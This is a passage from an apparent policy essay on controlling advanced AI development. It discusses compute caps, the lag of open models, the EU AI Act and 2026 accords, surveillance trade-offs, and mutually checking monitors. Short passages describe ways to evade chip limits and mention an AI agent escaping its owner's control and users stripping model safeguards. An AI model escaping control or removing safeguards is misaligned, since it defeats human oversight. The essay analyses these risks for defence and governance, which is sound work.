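The last row is hard to believe as a steady trend, but even at the slowest rate, in the first row, inspectors would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to less than one to keep the same protection for three years. They would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do that and think it would be wrong to try, so they want to restrict research as well as chips.

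Other developments could help people get around a limit. A group might train one model across many small clusters in different places, each within the rules. Inspectors could respond by limiting the memory in unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer, which a limit on training doesn't restrict. Interviews with human researchers become less useful as AI takes over more of the research, as it already has at Anthropic.

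Some evidence suggests that the table is too pessimistic. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may have come from training at a larger scale, because some methods help large models much more than small ones. If so, a worldwide cap would also slow progress in efficiency, and a group with 16 hidden chips would benefit less than the average figures imply.

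In either case, a government that waits for conclusive evidence of danger may be too late to act. Peter Barnett thinks that efficiency gains and the creation of dangerous models are almost impossible to reverse, and that the spread of chips would be difficult to reverse. A government that refuses inspections, he thinks, could later change its mind.

### Open models

Many developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI reported that the best of these open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. They compared the models using Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months. The true lag may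 be longer if developers of open models focus on scoring well on public tests.

Kimi K2.5 illustrates both problems for enforcement. The Chinese company Moonshot released this open model in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5. Kimi scored 148 on the index, compared with 150 for GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi took about one-eleventh as much computation to train, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. A cap on training computation low enough to stop GPT-5 could therefore have allowed a nearly equal model about half a year later.

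If governments restricted only the companies that sell closed models, they might gain about four months. If researchers have a 5% chance of solving safety each year, four months gives them less than a 2% chance. Publishing weights is also irreversible. Users can remove a model's safeguards, and its developer can't fix flaws in copies that other people hold.

But the lag during a race may not predict the lag during a halt. Followers learn from the leaders' published research and can train their models on the leaders' outputs. If the leaders stopped, the followers might catch up in four months and then progress much more slowly. A rule against publishing dangerous weights would also be easier to enforce than a ban on private research, because violations would be public. But it would reduce outside research on AI, which Bengio considers a real benefit of open models while they are too weak to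 be catastrophic.

### What the law requires now

The rules in force in early October 2026 are much weaker than these proposals. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand information, test a model, and order its developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market.

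The 10²⁵ threshold therefore triggers duties, whereas Aguirre's and MIRI's limits would forbid training. Aguirre also complains that the Act is weakly enforceable against American companies, exempts military AI, and does not prevent anyone from developing a superintelligence. An amendment to the Act that took effect in July postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

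The voluntary White House accord of 29 September calls for each signatory to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce it. The Associated Press called it an agreement to "self-police" (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). New York's RAISE Act will be binding, but developers do not have to register until November and the law does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq and WXXI News.

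The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The channel could make it less likely that one side mistakes an accident for an attack, and it resembles the early steps that Scher and colleagues recommend. But a company could comply with the agreement, the RAISE Act and the European rules and still train an AGI, and neither country has agreed to let the other inspect its chips.

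### Power, surveillance and cheating

A government that can locate every AI chip, switch it off and question researchers about their work could misuse those powers. Aguirre acknowledges that his plan looks a lot like nationalizing computing power, and Scher and colleagues admit that parts of theirs could help an authoritarian government. MIRI's treaty would also give the United States and China the leading role in deciding what everyone else may build.

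Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because if a company built and controlled a superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would hold more power than any government has ever had. They add that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities, controls exports and restricts the publication of nuclear research. The reply is good if superintelligence is otherwise likely to arrive soon. Someone who thinks it is a century away would be accepting the surveillance now for protection from a distant danger.

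The objection that chip inspections are too intrusive applies more strongly to the plan to build a safe agent first. A Friendly AI that prevented all rivals would have to monitor every computer capable of running one, and nobody could vote it out or outlast it.

Controls could also spread power more widely than MIRI's treaty would. Aguirre mentions chips that need licences signed by several authorities. If three of five governments had to sign, no two could approve a forbidden training run or block the other three. His scheme would report how much computation a customer used without revealing the data or the model. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could inspect a data centre's code and report only whether its owner was complying. These methods would protect privacy well as long as breaking the rules required enormous clusters, but less well if efficiency gains brought ordinary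 computers under the rules.

Cheating is harder to rule out. If inspectors had five independent ways to discover a secret project, each with a 30% chance of success, they would have an 83% chance of discovering it. But a government that hides the chips, supplies false electricity records and intimidates whistleblowers can defeat several methods at once. The Soviet biological weapons programme continued for decades under a treaty that had no inspectors. Bengio thinks a treaty needs both a shared interest, such as avoiding extinction, and a way to verify compliance. He hopes controls built into chips will provide that verification, but recommends several layers of protection because a large enough gain in efficiency could defeat them. He also argues that poorer countries would have no reason to join unless the treaty shared AI's benefits with them and stopped others from using AI to dominate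 them.

### Watchers that watch each other

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann look for protection that does not depend on a central authority. They expect knowledge of how to build AGI to spread quickly even if the first AGI stays confined, so they accept much of the inevitability premise. They think monitoring from above tends towards abuse, and that having citizens also watch the authorities limits abuse but destroys privacy. They prefer a network of automatic monitors that reveals information to people only when it detects something everyone has agreed in advance to treat as a warning.

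Their example is ThinThread, a surveillance system that William Binney developed at the US National Security Agency. It encrypted data about individuals, and analysts could read the data only if a judge found probable cause to connect the person with a serious crime. The agency cancelled ThinThread shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a similar system that lacked those protections. ThinThread shows that monitoring can be designed to protect privacy. But an organisation that runs such a system alone can easily remove the protections, so Peterson and colleagues want open designs and monitors that check one another.

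They developed this idea mainly for advanced weapons made by nanotechnology, the precise control of matter at the scale of atoms. Applied to AI, it would require monitors that could recognise dangerous training or behaviour, which nobody can yet do reliably. The network would also still concentrate power. Peterson and colleagues write that it would maintain "an effective monopoly of force" against monitors that broke the rules. No single government would control that force, but everyone would depend on the design being right.

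For AGI, they put more weight on making the world's computers secure. An agent that escapes its owner's control can do much less damage if it can't break into other systems. Programmers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, including ways to give each program only the permissions it needs. A company or a country can adopt these techniques without waiting for a treaty, and they still offer protection if attempts to prevent such agents fail.

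Scher and colleagues doubt that defence will be enough, because some attacks, such as the release of an engineered disease, may remain much cheaper to carry out than to stop. Secure computers would not help much against those. Peterson and colleagues worry instead that people will not install the defences. They expect governments and companies to respond to a major breach mostly by spending more on the methods that just failed. Replacing insecure software means rebuilding an industry worth trillions of dollars, so they recommend growing secure systems inside existing ones, much as cities reinforce old buildings against earthquakes when owners renovate.
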